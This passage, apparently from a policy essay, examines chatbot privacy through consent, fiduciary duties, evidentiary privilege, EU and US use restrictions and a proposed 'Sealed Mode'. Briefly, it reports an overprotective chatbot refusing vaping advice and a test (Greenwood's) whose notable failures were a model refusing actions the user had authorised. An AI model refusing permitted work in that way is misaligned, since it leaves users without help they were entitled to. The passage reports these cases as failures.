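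Disclosure can also do people good without solving a practical problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) cites substantial research linking the disclosure of personal thoughts and feelings to better psychological well-being. Much of the benefit may come from the closeness and trust that disclosure builds between people, so confiding in a chatbot may not bring the same benefit. Still, some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed felt less alone afterwards, and they would object to being told they had simply made a privacy mistake.

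The first standard is more useful because someone can check whether an answer needed a particular detail. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the details that people removed with AI help seem to have been unnecessary, since the answers were about as good without them.

The same standard helps to judge a chatbot's questions. "Is the pain worse when you lie down?" is a good question for Ruth because her answer could change the advice. "Which town do you live in?" usually isn't unless she wants to find a clinic. If a company trained its chatbot to ask only questions like the first, it would still learn a lot about her, but she would recognise the reason for each question.

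Ruth was evidently willing to talk, but that doesn't mean she agreed to training or human review, even when her disclosures were deliberate. The fact that she said a great deal isn't enough to conclude that she was manipulated, either.

### An experiment with ordinary chatbots

To find out whether people make an informed choice to disclose things or are led into it, researchers would need to study a commercial chatbot whose users bring their own problems. The users would agree to join a study of how people use chatbots, without knowing exactly what the researchers were comparing. The researchers would then randomly vary two things.

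Half the users would get the chatbot's usual warm replies and follow-up questions. The other half would get equally accurate replies from the same model, but without sympathy, and it would ask only what it needed to know to answer. Within each half, some users would also see a short notice whenever they were about to send something sensitive, stating whether the company trains on the chat, whether staff may read it and how long the company keeps it. The experiment would exclude conversations about suicide or other emergencies.

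Suppose people who see no notice disclose three personal details per conversation to the plain chatbot and five to the usual one. The important questions are whether people still disclose the extra two when they see the notice, and whether those details made the answers better. Independent judges could rate the answers without knowing which group they came from.

If people still gave the extra details after seeing the notice, and got better answers, they would appear to be making an informed trade. If they stopped giving those details and the answers were just as good, the chatbot's manner had been drawing out facts that informed users would have kept to themselves. If they stopped and got worse advice, the notice would have shown that they object to the company's uses, but they would have lost some of the help they came for. Limiting those uses would then serve them better than warning them.

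The same experiment could test whether people's answers at sign-up still hold after they have disclosed something sensitive. Researchers would ask everyone at the start whether the company may train on their chats. A month later, they would show each person a few of their own conversations, including a sensitive one, and ask whether the company may train on each. If half of those who had agreed at sign-up refused once they saw what they had written about their health or marriage, the original agreement would be a poor guide to what they wanted. If nearly all of them gave the same answer, the delay between agreeing and disclosing would matter much less than critics suppose.

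## Fiduciary duties for chatbot companies

If users can't foresee what they will confide, or what a company will later do with it, the law could place more of the responsibility on the company. A company can now cite the user's agreement in its defense. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit about disclosures to third parties. It argued that "all of plaintiff's claims are barred because she consented" to its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

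Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone who has entrusted you with power or information. A doctor who sold a patient's medical notes would therefore struggle to defend the sale by pointing to a form in the waiting room that mentioned it. Several scholars want chatbot companies to owe their users a similar duty.

### How fiduciary law works

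In most business dealings, each side may put its own interests first as long as it doesn't lie or break the contract. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1928 that a trustee is held to "something stricter than the morals of the market place."

Some relationships, such as that between lawyer and client, are fiduciary by nature. In other cases, a court looks at the facts to see whether one person relied on another's judgment or discretion, and whether this gave the other person power to take advantage. Usually, the other person must also have invited or accepted that trust.

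Ruth's doctor has the main duties of a fiduciary. His duty of loyalty forbids him to take a secret payment from a scanning clinic for referring her, even if the clinic is a good one. His duty of care requires him to examine her with reasonable skill, and his duty of confidentiality forbids him to tell Martin about the headaches. He must also tell her about any interest of his own that might affect his advice.

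A person who breaches these duties may have to pay for the harm, but a court can also make them hand over what they gained. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client lost nothing. That rule would matter for chatbot users, who can rarely prove that a particular use of their data cost them money.

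Outsiders who persuade someone to breach a duty of confidentiality can be liable too. In 1965 a federal court in Ohio held that a patient could sue an insurance company for persuading his doctor to disclose confidential information. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user might have a claim against a data broker that persuaded the chatbot company to hand over the user's conversations.

### From online services to chatbots

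The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr suggested in a 2001 article that some internet providers were already fiduciaries of their users. Solove, who didn't know of Kerr's article, argued in a 2004 book that the law should treat any company that collects and uses people's personal information as their fiduciary.

In 2016 Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, popularized the idea under the name "information fiduciaries". He was trying to solve a problem in American law, where companies can argue that a privacy law violates the First Amendment by restricting what they may say about people. But nobody thinks a doctor has a free-speech right to gossip about patients. If online companies had a similar relationship with their users, Balkin argued, legislators would have more room to regulate them.

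Richards and Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty in 2021. It would forbid companies from processing data or designing digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would therefore also cover consent screens. A company that hid the "refuse" button would be disloyal even before it used any data.

Legislatures and courts did not impose fiduciary duties on social media and search companies. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks says this is because users of digital platforms don't delegate a defined task to the platform or depend on it as they depend on an adviser. Someone looking at holiday photographs on Facebook, for example, isn't asking Facebook for advice. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and Marks argues that these products cultivate the sort of trust that fiduciary law has always required.

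The interviews about empathetic chatbots support part of this argument, since a few users took a chatbot's sympathetic manner as a sign that their data was safe. But nearly all of those users knew the empathy was simulated, so the interviews don't show that a court would find their trust reasonable.

### Who would owe the duty

Four proposals from 2026 would cover quite different companies. In a post for TeachPrivacy, his training company, Solove calls fiduciary regulation of technology companies "long overdue", especially where people use AI for healthcare or therapy. He would apply it to any powerful organisation that holds personal data, including schools and government agencies.

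In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Software can't pay damages, so the fiduciary duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

Marks would hold the deployer responsible, meaning the company that offers the chatbot to users. Whether the company owes a duty would depend on how it markets and designs the chatbot, how the chatbot presents itself, and how people rely on it. Cases would range from a product sold as a therapist to a system that users treat as an authority even though it was never presented as one.

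Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, limit their proposal to agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. Both the company that trained the underlying model and the one that deployed the agent would owe a fiduciary duty, but only within the task the user delegated. They would start with healthcare and finance.

| Proposal | Who owes the duty | Would it cover Ruth's question about headaches? |
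|---|---|---|
| Solove | Any powerful holder of personal data | Yes |
| Erickson | Companies that design and deploy adviser-like chatbots | Probably |
| Marks | The deployer, depending on the product and how people rely on it | Perhaps, and more likely if the company promotes the chatbot for health advice |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers of agents | Not unless she asks it to do something, such as book an appointment |

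The limit in the last row is awkward. If Ruth tells an agent to book a doctor's appointment and explains why, the company must be loyal in how it uses what she told it, but if she only asks whether she should see a doctor, the company can use the same facts as it likes. This limit makes the law easier to write, but it leaves out most of what people confide.

The proposals also differ on whether new legislation is needed. Marks thinks courts can impose the duty now by examining the facts, as they always have with new kinds of relationship. Genasci Smith and colleagues think judges are unlikely to impose it on their own. They rely on agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf and requires the person giving instructions to have direct control over the agent. Agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship, so a court could reject a duty based on agency law and still accept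 Marks's approach, though companies would then learn what they owed case by case.

### Advertising, training and human review

Advertising produces the clearest breach. If a hotel chain paid a chatbot company to recommend its hotels, and the company hid this from a user who asked the chatbot for the best place to stay, the company would be taking a kickback, which all four proposals would forbid.

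Choosing ads from what people have confided is nearly as hard to defend. Marks's duty of confidentiality would protect users from "unauthorized monetization" of what they share, and the duty of loyalty would forbid companies from exploiting their emotional reliance. A company couldn't use Ruth's worries about her health and her mortgage to pick her ads merely because she had left a setting on. ChatGPT's personalised ads in the US work in roughly the way these duties would forbid, though OpenAI has exclusions for sensitive subjects.

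Labelled ads based only on the current topic are a harder case. An ad for running shoes below a running plan does the user little harm, but an ad for an expensive loan below a question about rent arrears might do a lot, even though the company chose both in the same way. Balkin accepted that a company could fund a free service through advertising without automatically breaching its duty, but someone would still have to decide which ads were disloyal.

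The comparison with doctors can support or count against training on users' conversations. A doctor who treats Ruth learns from her case and uses that experience with the next patient, and nobody considers this a betrayal. But the doctor can't publish Ruth's medical notes or sell them to a textbook company. Training resembles the doctor's ordinary learning if the model picks up only general patterns, but it is closer to publication if the model can repeat Ruth's words.

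The answer also depends on what loyalty requires. Erickson would bar companies from using information in ways that harm the user. That would permit a good deal of training, since the risk to any one person is probably small. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require informed consent for any use beyond carrying out the user's instructions. Under their rule, a company that trained an agent on users' information by default would be in breach even if no user was harmed.

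Loyalty to "users" is also ambiguous when their interests differ. Training on Ruth's message might improve the answer her neighbour gets next year. A hospital has a duty to each patient, so it can't enrol one in a study without asking just because the results would help the others. If chatbot companies owe each user the same kind of duty, the benefit to other users isn't enough to justify training on Ruth's message without asking her.

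Fiduciary duties would allow some human review of conversations. Lawyers have paralegals and doctors have secretaries who type their letters, and all of them must keep what they learn about clients or patients confidential. The duty of care might even require human review. A company would be careless if it never checked whether its chatbot was giving dangerous advice about headaches, and software may not catch every mistake.

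It is less clear whether the company could send conversations to outside contractors to rate the style of the replies. Its case would be stronger if it used few reviewers, gave them only what they needed, and bound them to secrecy, but very weak if it let users believe that nobody was reading. Two ChatGPT users have made roughly that accusation in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A fiduciary would have to justify the review as well as show that a help page had mentioned it.

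In all three cases, a court would judge whether the company was loyal when it used the data. This is the theory's biggest advantage over consent. A company that began charging sleeping-tablet makers for access to its night-time users could be in breach even if Ruth hadn't foreseen this when she opened her account.

A fiduciary duty would protect Ruth's brother less than it protects her, because the company would owe it to her as its customer. Confidentiality would cover what she said about his tumour along with everything else, as it does when she gives a doctor her family history. But if she waived it, he would probably have no claim.

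### When the user waives the duty

A user might well be able to waive this duty. Fiduciary law often allows otherwise disloyal conduct if the person it protects agrees. Erickson quotes a definition under which loyalty rules out self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent". Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow advertising, training and even sales to third parties with informed consent. A company could then ask for consent with a box on the screen, leaving users no better protected than before.

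But fiduciaries must do more to get a valid waiver. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, sets out the usual conditions. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact it knows or should know that could reasonably affect the decision. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. It would be hard to meet these conditions with a term like "We may use your content to improve our services."

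Even under a fiduciary rule, most users wouldn't read a long explanation, and the company couldn't tell them what a future model might infer. But a strict rule would shift the burden of misunderstanding from the user to the company. The company would have to stop if it couldn't show that the user had agreed on proper terms, whereas under notice and consent it can often go ahead when the user has misunderstood.

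That protection would disappear if judges accepted ordinary click-through agreements as waivers. Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms of service, because they would be encouraging people to trust them while refusing the responsibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't explain in their brief how a company should obtain informed consent, although under their proposal users' protection from training would depend mostly on how it does so.

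Clients also can't waive every conflict of interest. A lawyer can't represent both sides in the same trial, even if both want to save money that way. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) takes this approach to advertising. The model law would let adults consent to training but would ban companies from using chats to target ads, even if the user agreed.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

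The best-known critique of the information fiduciary idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a 2019 article by the legal scholars Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen. It is mainly about Facebook and similar platforms, but chatbot companies now raise many of the same problems.

Khan and Pozen pointed out that directors of American companies already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling access to it, serving shareholders will regularly harm users. Doctors also want to be paid, but they can earn a living by treating patients well. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to two groups whose interests conflicted so deeply.

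Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A legal duty to users would limit what directors could do for shareholders, just as a pollution law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

This answers the legal objection but does less about the commercial pressure, because a company under that pressure will look for the least demanding interpretation of "loyal", and its users will seldom find out. If an agent books a slightly worse hotel because the chain is a partner, the customer doesn't see the alternatives and loses perhaps $30. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, and they want Congress to pass a general privacy law and require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC.

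Khan and Pozen also found the duty too vague. A lawyer can ask a client what she wants, but a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of clients and may have to guess what is best for each. Erickson admits that the boundaries are difficult. If a user asks for advice on vaping, for example, a loyal chatbot might answer and mention the risks, while an overprotective one would refuse. Erickson leaves such cases to "careful, context-dependent deliberation", so an engineer would still not know what to build.

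One response is to write the duties down as specific behaviour. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) drafted a contract under which a company promises, for example, not to let a seller's payments influence a recommendation without disclosing them. Greenwood then gave these duties to GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. Another model judged that GPT-4o mini had acted as a fiduciary should in 33 of them. Greenwood was most interested in the failures where it refused to do something the user had authorised.

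The test shows that a company can turn some of the duties into instructions that a model can follow. It offers very little evidence about loyalty when there is a conflict of interest, since only two of the 40 scenarios included one that the test could score. It also measured what the model did for the user, but most disputes about training and review concern what the company does with the conversation afterwards.

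Khan and Pozen worried most that fiduciary duties would make a bad business model respectable. Legislators might give companies the flattering title of fiduciary and leave their data collection alone, when in Khan and Pozen's view they should be breaking up monopolies or banning targeted advertising. Balkin answered that fiduciary duties are compatible with competition law and other reforms.

They are compatible in principle, but legislators have limited time, and companies would prefer the mildest measure. Users might also trust a chatbot company more, and tell it more, if it could call itself a fiduciary and still use their chats for advertising once they had clicked "agree". Khan and Pozen's objection would then be right, but it is weaker against a version like Marks's, which would by default stop companies from profiting from what users confide.

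### What the terms of service say about loyalty

In April 2026, Greenwood examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in a study commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative. None of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty to its users, though Greenwood found no explicit denial of one either. The terms mostly shift risk to users by warning them not to rely on the answers and by limiting the company's liability. Google, for example, warns users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, and caps its liability at $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Paying for a subscription made no real difference to these terms.

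Business contracts are more explicit. OpenAI's states that the company and its customer are independent contractors, not "legal partners or agents". Consumers may therefore have a slightly better argument than businesses that a fiduciary relationship exists, though Greenwood warns against inferring a duty of loyalty from ordinary consumer terms.

Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent. They promise to use client data only to provide the service, not for unrelated training. Lawyers couldn't safely use the software otherwise. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are "a market choice, not an inevitability", and suggests that companies could sell loyalty as a premium feature. That would help people who can pay but do little for someone on a free plan, whose conversations help cover the cost of the service.

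### Keeping conversations out of court

Even a loyal company might have to give Ruth's message to a stranger if a court ordered it to. A duty of confidentiality limits what a doctor or lawyer may choose to reveal, but a court can generally override it. To keep a conversation out of evidence, a person needs a privilege, a rule that protects certain communications from compulsory disclosure. American courts recognise privileges for clients talking to their lawyers and patients talking to their psychotherapists, but no general privilege for people talking to chatbots.

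A court order can override a user's settings, as happened in the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. This litigation hold applied even to people who had pressed "delete" and had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's general obligation to preserve conversations ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

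Courts have disagreed about how to treat people who use chatbots for legal problems. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, as Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative and said he had planned to show the results to his lawyer. Rakoff's main reason was that Claude isn't a lawyer. He also held that the exchanges weren't confidential. A critic in Lawfare objected that he had treated Anthropic's privacy policy as decisive on confidentiality.

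If other judges follow this reasoning, a policy that users never read could both give the company permission to use their conversations and help an opponent argue that those conversations were never private.

In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff got the law wrong. Courts already protect some conversations with accountants and interpreters when a client needs their help to deal with a lawyer, and Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots. They argue that training on a conversation shouldn't automatically remove the protection, because the law doesn't expect clients to study "the technical fine print of an online service."

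Other rulings in 2026 favored users, but they are narrow. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her employment discrimination case, and a federal court in Michigan refused to make her hand over the logs. It relied on the work-product rule, which protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. A Colorado court ruled similarly in *Morgan v. V2X*, although the other side had asked only which AI program the plaintiff used. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reported that a Texas court had also protected someone's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. But in June a New York judge refused to block a warrant for another defendant's ChatGPT prompts in *United States v. Kim*. Such a defendant can sometimes still ask the court to keep investigators from reading the privileged parts.

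None of these decisions would protect Ruth, who wasn't preparing a lawsuit. If she and Martin divorced, or if a life insurer accused her of hiding her symptoms, the other side could ask for her message about the headaches.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025 and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. Robbins replies in *Against an AI Privilege* that such a rule would be premature, unworkable, and inconsistent with how privileges have developed. The International Center for Law & Economics explains in *AI Privilege* that established privileges protect relationships with a defined purpose, in which the professional has duties of their own. Chatbot companies have accepted no comparable duties. It is also hard to justify keeping a conversation from a judge when the company can use it for training or advertising.

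This suggests that fiduciary duties should come before a privilege. A company that promised confidentiality, and could prove it kept that promise, would have a much better claim to the kind of privilege lawyers have. The privacy scholar Peter Swire told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", where the company clearly announced that its chatbot was acting as a lawyer or doctor (*Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*).

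A broad privilege would also conceal evidence that other people need. In February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 people. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. In early December, a federal judge in California ordered the public release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential and that the judge removed most of the redactions. When a company is the defendant, secrecy can protect it as much as the user. Any privilege would have to belong to users and include exceptions for crime and public safety.

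Legislators could protect conversations from the government without creating a privilege. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would require officials to get a wiretap warrant before making a company hand over the conversations. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a federal People-First Chatbot Act based on the model, according to EPIC (2026), one of the groups that wrote it. The model's warrant clause applies to government bodies and doesn't mention private opponents such as Martin's divorce lawyer.

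A company can also build its service so that it can't read or keep the conversations, so it has nothing to hand over. But the user may still have a copy. The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that a Washington Post review found a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts, many of them from users' own devices. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that court filings now include a teenage boy's question to ChatGPT about what his father meant by a remark about a $1 million settlement.

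## Limits on use that users cannot sign away

An employee can't agree to work for less than the minimum wage, even if she understands the bargain and has good reasons to want the job. If the law let her waive the minimum, employers could put a waiver in every contract, and the minimum would soon protect nobody. Fiduciary duties can have the same weakness, because the person they protect can often waive them. The remaining alternative is to treat some uses of chats like wages below the minimum, and forbid or limit them even if the user agrees.

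A use restriction is a legal or technical limit on what a company may do with data that applies whether or not the user agrees. It can protect Ruth from uses she couldn't foresee, and it can protect her brother too.

### Four kinds of limit

Data minimisation lets a company handle only the data it needs for a purpose. Purpose limitation confines data to the purpose for which the company collected it. Other limits ban a named use outright, such as advertising. A retention cap makes the company delete data after a set time.

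| Limit | What it would mean for Ruth's message | What a stricter consent rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The company may not log her location if it can answer without it | Make the company ask before logging her location |
| Purpose limitation | The company may use the message to answer her, but not to train a model | Make the company ask separately about training |
| Ban on a named use | The company may not use the message to choose an ad | Keep personalised ads off until she turns them on |
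| Retention cap | The company must delete the message after, say, 30 days | Let her choose how long the company keeps it |

Each limit has gaps. A company barred from using chats to choose ads may still train models on them, and deleting a message after 30 days does not change a model already trained on it.

How much data minimisation protects users depends heavily on who chooses the purpose. If the company does, as under India's act, it can choose model training and then argue that it needs nearly every conversation. A legislature can prevent this by defining necessary data as what is needed to provide the service the user asked for.

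The GDPR's limits on collecting and keeping data apply even when a user consents, so a company that has her agreement to train on her chats still can't keep them for longer than training requires. The GDPR also limits the purposes for which a company can use her data, but this limit depends partly on consent, because the company can usually use the data for a new purpose if she agrees to it. The regulation doesn't set a number of days for keeping data, so each company has to work out how long it needs the data. American rules on children under 13, revised in 2025, forbid online services from keeping children's data indefinitely, but they don't set a number of days either.

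A fixed cap on how long companies keep chats would be easier to check. It would also protect users from other people's lawsuits, because a judge cannot order a company to preserve chats it has already deleted.

### Training without consent in Europe

European companies that train on chats mostly rely on the legitimate interests test instead of consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published an opinion on how this test applies to AI models.

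A company must meet three conditions. First, it must have a lawful interest that it can state precisely and that is real rather than speculative. The Board accepted that developing a conversational assistant could qualify. Second, training on personal data must be necessary for that interest, so the company would fail if it could improve its model just as well with chats from volunteers or with invented conversations. Third, users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's.

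In that last step, the company has to consider how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people, and whether they would reasonably expect the training. The Board thought that mentioning a practice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that people expect it. Grosse and Ebert surveyed weekly chatbot users in Britain and found that only about a third knew that the company trained on what they typed. If people in the EU know as little, a company would struggle to show that most of its users expect the training. The company can improve its position with safeguards, such as removing identifying details, waiting between collecting chats and training on them, or letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

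If the company fails the test, it can't train on this basis even if no user has complained, so to that extent the test restricts use. But the company could ask for consent instead, so users could still sign the protection away. If the company passes, it doesn't need users' agreement, although they keep a right to object under Article 21. The company also carries out the test itself, and a regulator may not review the result for years, if ever.

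The Board also concluded that a finished model isn't anonymous if it is reasonably likely to reveal personal data from its training set, so the GDPR still applies to it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset, or in serious cases order it to erase the model. Erasing a model would hurt a developer far more than most fines, and it would undo the training, which withdrawing consent can't do.

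### The Italian fine and what came of it

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to test these rules against ChatGPT. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company told users too little and trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for the missing legal basis. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

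A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the order to run the campaign, as OpenAI's law firm, WSGR, noted in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

The court's reasons, published in May, concerned jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers chiefly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but it set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court held that the Garante lacked jurisdiction from then on. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on people's data.

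PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, which is too strong unless "launch" is meant narrowly. In May 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) explains that the Garante found Luka lacked an appropriate legal basis, gave users unclear information and had no effective age checks. Even so, two Italian decisions, one of them annulled, are a thin enforcement record for rules that cover hundreds of millions of people.

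Regulators have changed some practices without a lasting fine. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer notices and a form that Europeans could use to object to training. In 2024 the Irish authority took X, the social network, to court over its chatbot Grok, and X agreed never to train Grok on European users' public posts from about three months of that year. Only the Irish case produced a real limit on use, and it concerned posts rather than chats.

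The EU's Court of Justice also strengthened notice requirements in *EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 ruling that Constantin applies to ChatGPT's human reviewers. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that the agency's duty to inform people didn't depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, but it also accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't find out whose it is. The ruling requires companies to tell users more, but it doesn't restrict what they do with users' chats after that.

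### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would make it legally safer for companies to train AI without consent. A new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or run AI.

The EU's member states, negotiating in the Council, first opposed the idea. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 took "an explicit stance against" it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October the Council agreed a position that includes it as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

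None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then has to negotiate with the Council. Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October.

People disagree about how much the article would change. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026) that the law would automatically assume that AI companies' interests override users' rights. On that reading, a company could train on decades of old chats and posts without asking anyone. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads the article more narrowly, noting that it refers to the existing legal basis, which includes weighing the company's interests against the user's.

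The narrower reading fits the wording that KIberblick describes, and companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI, subject to a case-by-case assessment, as the June commentary *Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor said in February that the addition was unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Still, a clause written specifically for AI could lead regulators to approve training in doubtful cases, which may be the most likely way for noyb's fear to come true.

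Using messages like Ruth's for training would depend on a separate exception for sensitive data. KIberblick explains that the exception would cover such data only if it was in a training set incidentally, meaning the company didn't set out to collect it. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, stop it from appearing in answers or reaching other companies. This exception seems hard to apply to training on chats. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in about a fifth of donated ChatGPT conversations, and a company that knows this can't easily call such information incidental.

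The Council would also write part of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the GDPR, so that coded data would not count as personal for a third party that couldn't identify anyone from it. The GDPR would still cover contractors who review chats on a company's behalf, but it might not cover an independent firm that bought coded chats.

### Maryland, Utah and the FTC

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026. It is one of the few American laws that judge a company's need for data by what the customer requested. A company may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data only if strictly necessary for that product or service, and may not sell it. The consumer's consent doesn't lift either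 of these restrictions on sensitive data.

A chatbot company needs Ruth's symptoms to answer her, but it doesn't need to train on them. If her message counts as sensitive, the law seems to rule out training on it even if she has agreed. But the act defines consumer health data as data that a company *uses to identify* someone's health status. A company could argue that training doesn't do this, because its aim is to improve a model, not to find out whether Ruth is ill.

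For ordinary chats, the act restricts collection more than later use. Once a company has collected a message to answer it, it needs consent to use the message for another purpose unless that purpose is reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes it announced. So whether a company may train on a chat about someone's rent could still depend on a sentence in its privacy policy.

Utah's legislature took a narrower approach in 2025, with a law on mental health chatbots. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe it can. The supplier may not sell a user's messages or share them with third parties, apart from a few exceptions such as contractors that keep the service running. It also may not use the messages to decide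 whether to show the user an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. Ads chosen without using the messages are still legal if they are labelled.

The advertising rule is a real restriction on use because users can't switch it off. But the law doesn't stop a supplier from training its own model on their messages, and it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone uses for comfort. Breaches can cost up to $2,500 each.

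New York and California also regulate companion chatbots under laws that took effect in November 2025 and January 2026. These laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, rather than limit what companies do with the conversations. The model bill behind the People-First Chatbot Act, now before Congress, is closer to Utah's law because it includes an advertising ban.

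To test whether companies obey the Maryland and Utah laws, a researcher could open identical accounts in, for example, Maryland and a neighbouring state with a weaker law, then compare the settings, notices and ads. Checking what a company does on its own servers, including training, would require a regulator with the power to demand records.

At the federal level, the FTC has imposed limits on individual companies after they broke the rules. It accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of promising to keep users' health information private and then passing some of it to Facebook and other advertising companies. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

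The same year, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant, Alexa. The FTC and the Justice Department accused the company of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and failing to honour some parents' deletion requests. The settlement required Amazon to delete certain recordings and barred it from training its algorithms on them. Alexa is a conversational product, so this case is the closest to one about how companies use chatbot conversations.

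Both orders bind only the company concerned, and the BetterHelp case depended largely on a broken promise. A company that announces an unpopular practice in its policy is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must show that the practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC could use this power even against a practice that a company had announced, but it would be difficult to prove that training on one more conversation causes substantial harm.

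### Sealed Mode

A company could also limit itself. Christakis contrasts promise-based privacy, which relies on policies and settings that a company can change, with constraint-based privacy, in which the system's design limits what the company's staff and software can do. His proposed Sealed Mode would begin with health and wellbeing and have six protections.

1. The company would not train on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it defined beforehand.
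2. The chatbot could remember details such as allergies and medication if the user allowed it, but only within Sealed Mode, and she could see and delete them.
3. The company would show no ads there and would not use the conversations to choose ads elsewhere.
4. It would delete conversations quickly by default.
5. Staff would not read random samples, and could see a conversation only in exceptional cases that met written criteria.
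6. Staff who needed access would get only as much as the task required, and unalterable logs would record what they opened for outside reviewers to check.

Unlike a temporary chat, a sealed one would let Ruth return three weeks later to a chatbot that still knew about her headaches.

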